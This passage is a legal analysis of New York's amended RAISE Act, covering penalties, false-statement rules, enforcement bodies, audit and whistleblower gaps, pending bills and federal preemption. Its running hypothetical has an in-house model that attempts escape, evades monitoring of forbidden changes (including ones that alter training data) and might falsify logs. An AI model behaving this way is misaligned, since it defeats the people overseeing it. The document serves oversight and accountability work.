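If the company sent no summaries for the four quarters of 2027, the maximum penalty would rise to $10 million, counting one first violation and three later ones. The company could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a judgment on an earlier one, a point the Act does not settle. That reading would reduce the maximum to $4 million.

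A company must keep unredacted text for five years, but the listed penalties don't cover a failure to do so unless the company's framework promises to keep the text. The law therefore only weakly protects the text that would show whether a redaction was honest.

The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. If the laboratory's model escapes and injures someone, the laboratory must report this within 72 hours, but the enforcement section sets no penalty for failing to report or for lying about the danger. Under the original text, the laboratory would have faced the full $10 million penalty.

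Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law may fill part of this gap. It lets the attorney general issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop a business from acting illegally, if the illegality is repeated or persistent. The amended Act preserves remedies under existing law, so the attorney general could probably use this section against a laboratory that repeatedly hides incidents, or against the example company if it keeps skipping the reviews it promised. The section would help little with a single unreported incident. A company could also object that the legislature deliberately penalized only four failures and provided only one kind of penalty.

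Neither text lets private individuals sue for a violation of the Act itself.

### False statements

The original text banned a large developer from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about its required documents, so the attorney general would have had to prove that the company knew.

The amended text drops that condition. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The rule does not apply to a statement that was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so an honest but careless mistake is still a violation.

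A company's summary might claim that an engineer approves every change because its author relied on an old policy and did not know about the new practice. Under the original text, the company would have had a fair defense. Under the amended text, it would have to explain why nobody checked the approval records before filing, and it probably could not.

The amended rule is also broader because it covers statements outside required documents as well as those in them. It applies to what the chief executive says about an in-house model in an interview and to what the company tells DIGIT in confidence.

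The amended text is weaker on omissions because it does not mention them. Suppose the company reports that its monitoring caught 41 of 50 forbidden changes, but leaves out that four of the nine it missed altered training data. The original text explicitly covered omissions, though the state had to prove knowledge. Under the amended text, the state would have to argue that the summary as a whole is misleading. That argument seems right here, since the missing fact concerns the successor model, but a company could reply that a summary always leaves something out.

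A statement that turns out to be wrong is not automatically a violation. If a test between January and July finds a way past the monitoring, the January assessment may still have been reasonable when the developer made it, but the developer could not reasonably repeat its conclusion in July.

### The three institutions

DIGIT has little time to build a staff before the Act takes effect. On 21 September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, would oversee the rollout as deputy director. The state had not specified the office's final size, according to Finance.ua. DIGIT can fine companies that do not register, but the attorney general brings lawsuits over the contents of a summary or framework.

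On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for those lawsuits. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Ten days after the announcement, the office was still seeking attorneys for it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026), which describes the unit as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI.

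In-house frontier models will be a small part of the work of the attorney general's AI enforcement unit. It will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, synthetic performers in advertising, intimate images and data security. Most of these subjects draw complaints from the public, but in-house models rarely do. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also lend technical expertise to investigations across the office.

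The third institution is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is to help DIGIT review frameworks and will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers, more than five times the $10.4 million the state has budgeted for carrying out the Act. But the Act does not mention the center, and no company has to let it test an unreleased model, so it could compare an in-house model with a company's claims only if the company agreed.

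### What DIGIT could require by rule

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules "as needed" to implement the Act. DIGIT may also consider new reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. California's SB 53 gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power, so New York can fill gaps in the shared wording through rules, while California would have to pass another law.

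| Possible rule | Within DIGIT's power? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Define when a company uses a model "extensively internally" | Very probably | The Act leaves the phrase undefined, and DIGIT implements the Act |
| Prescribe a form for summaries, with test results and levels of staff access | Probably | This is additional reporting about safety |
| Make companies send their frameworks to DIGIT | Yes; the unredacted version is open to dispute | Section 1429 names the transmission of frameworks |
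| Make companies keep test records | Arguable | Keeping a record is neither reporting nor publishing it |
| Require a yearly outside audit | Probably not | The legislature removed audits from the bill in 2025 |
| Forbid the use of a dangerous model | Almost certainly not | The legislature repealed the ban, and section 1429 concerns information |

If DIGIT defined extensive use with a threshold of 200 staff or any access to weights, the example company's framework would have to explain how it reviews both the coding and the successor work. The company could no longer choose a measure that left out its 12 researchers.

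The form would do more to expose errors. A developer would find it harder to defend an invented figure for the share of changes an engineer approved than a vague assurance, and DIGIT could compare the figure with the previous quarter's. A large developer that refused to fill in the form would probably face the ordinary penalties, since a document required by a rule under the Act is arguably "required to be published or transmitted under this article". DIGIT could also ask smaller developers for reports, but the enforcement section would still set no penalty for those developers.

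DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet. National Law Review's guide from late November relies on DFS guidance for the quarterly deadlines and cites no regulation. Agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, so companies will probably have to write their first frameworks without a definition of extensive use.

### Audits and employees who report risks

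The bill as introduced would also have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act. The auditor could have seen unredacted material and would have had to produce a report, signed by the lead auditor, describing any violations and assessing the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

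The same bill would have protected employees who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was not breaking any law. It would also have covered corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. A company that retaliated could have owed the employee up to $10,000 per violation. Neither the audits nor these protections are in the New York State Senate's print of the passed bill or in the amended text.

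California's SB 53 kept protection for employees, but only for those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who uses the model only to write billing software is outside that group, even though they may be the first to see it falsify a log.

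New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, covers more people. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before they go to a public body. An engineer who reports that the April summary is false, knowing that it is, has good protection because the false summary is a violation. A researcher who fears that the successor will be uncontrollable has weaker protection, because a company can call that danger speculative. The dropped clause would have protected the researcher better.

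The attorney general is already asking tech workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Her office issued an alert about a portal for these reports in September, according to Spangler.

Illinois instead chose independent audits in its SB 315. New York could benefit from these audits if a company covered by both laws followed the same framework in each state, but the RAISE Act does not give New York officials a right to see the Illinois auditor's report.

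### The verification bill of May 2026

Senator Gounardes again proposed yearly checks on 15 May 2026, in bill S10373. As printed by the New York State Senate (2026), the bill would require a large frontier developer to hire a *third party verifier* each year. The verifier would report on whether the company had followed its framework, where the framework was too unclear to check, whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements to the public or the state conflicted with the findings.

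The verifier would see far more about internal use than DIGIT does now. The company would have to provide:

- everything it had sent to DIGIT, which includes the internal-use summaries and incident reports;
- unredacted versions of its published documents, including the framework's chapter on internal use;
- any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment.

At the example company, the last item should include the approval records. A verifier who compared them with the April summary would find the false claim about engineers and would have to report the conflict. DIGIT and the attorney general could inspect the full report on request, but it would be exempt from the public-records law. The public would get a summary within 60 days of the report's completion.

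The company would choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the bill would prohibit payment that depends on the result and bar either side from having a financial stake in the other. From 2029, companies could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT, which could also temporarily bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with developers.

A verifier would measure the company against its own framework, so the bill would help the state find violations of that framework but would do little to make a lenient one stricter.

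In early June, the bill was still with the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. Gounardes proposed outside checks again in October, so the bill has probably not moved since. Bills in New York lapse at the end of the legislature's two-year term, so he will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

The same is true of his October bill, S10731, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would require audits by state-licensed examiners and quarterly reports on how much of their AI research companies have automated. According to StateScoop, the attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, and DIGIT could limit the computing power companies use for training and automated research. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the current maximum penalties would apply per day and that a senior officer would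 have to certify filings. A first violation lasting 30 days could then cost a company $30 million instead of $1 million.

The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, even if they sold nothing. The laboratory has spent $400 million, so it would still not be covered.

### Federal law and lawsuits

No federal law now overrides the Act. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and announces a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

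A company could challenge the Act under the *Dormant Commerce Clause*, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. MultiState thinks it could help the state that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York. The example company would have a weak case because its own engineers develop the model in New York City. A company with one remote employee in the state would have a better one.

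Articles in EconoTimes and National Law Review from the second half of November mention no lawsuit against the Act. That is only weak evidence that there is none, and a company may prefer to wait to sue until the state tries to enforce the law.

The most direct threat in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026. It would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. New York could have argued that duties on in-house office work target use rather than development, but most of the RAISE Act would have been at risk. House Democrats rejected the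 draft within hours.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only state laws less strict than its own rules. The reworked bill would also require disclosure and audits from companies whose AI systems help build new models. If it passed, the RAISE Act's summaries might survive while stricter federal rules replaced its incident rules. But the president could veto the bill, and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so it looks unlikely that a federal law will displace the RAISE Act soon.

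### Evidence to request from the example company

An examiner checking the example company's first summary could ask it for these items:

- **Access records since 1 January 2027**, to check when ordinary use began and whether 600 engineers, 12 researchers and 20 testers is the true count.
- **The history of the model's permissions**, to show when it could first start training runs or reach the weights.
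- **The signed decision to allow in-house use**, with the test results that the committee saw.
- **Transcripts of all 200 escape tests**, with the rule for counting an attempt. The company reported one attempt, and its limit is two.
- **The 50 forbidden changes from the monitoring test**, including the nine that monitoring missed and what the company did about them.
- **Approval records for company code**, with times. An engineer who approved a thousand-line change in four seconds did not review it.
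- **Command logs from the successor project**, including any gaps.
- **Staff warnings and decisions not to report an event**, with the time at which each person learned the facts.
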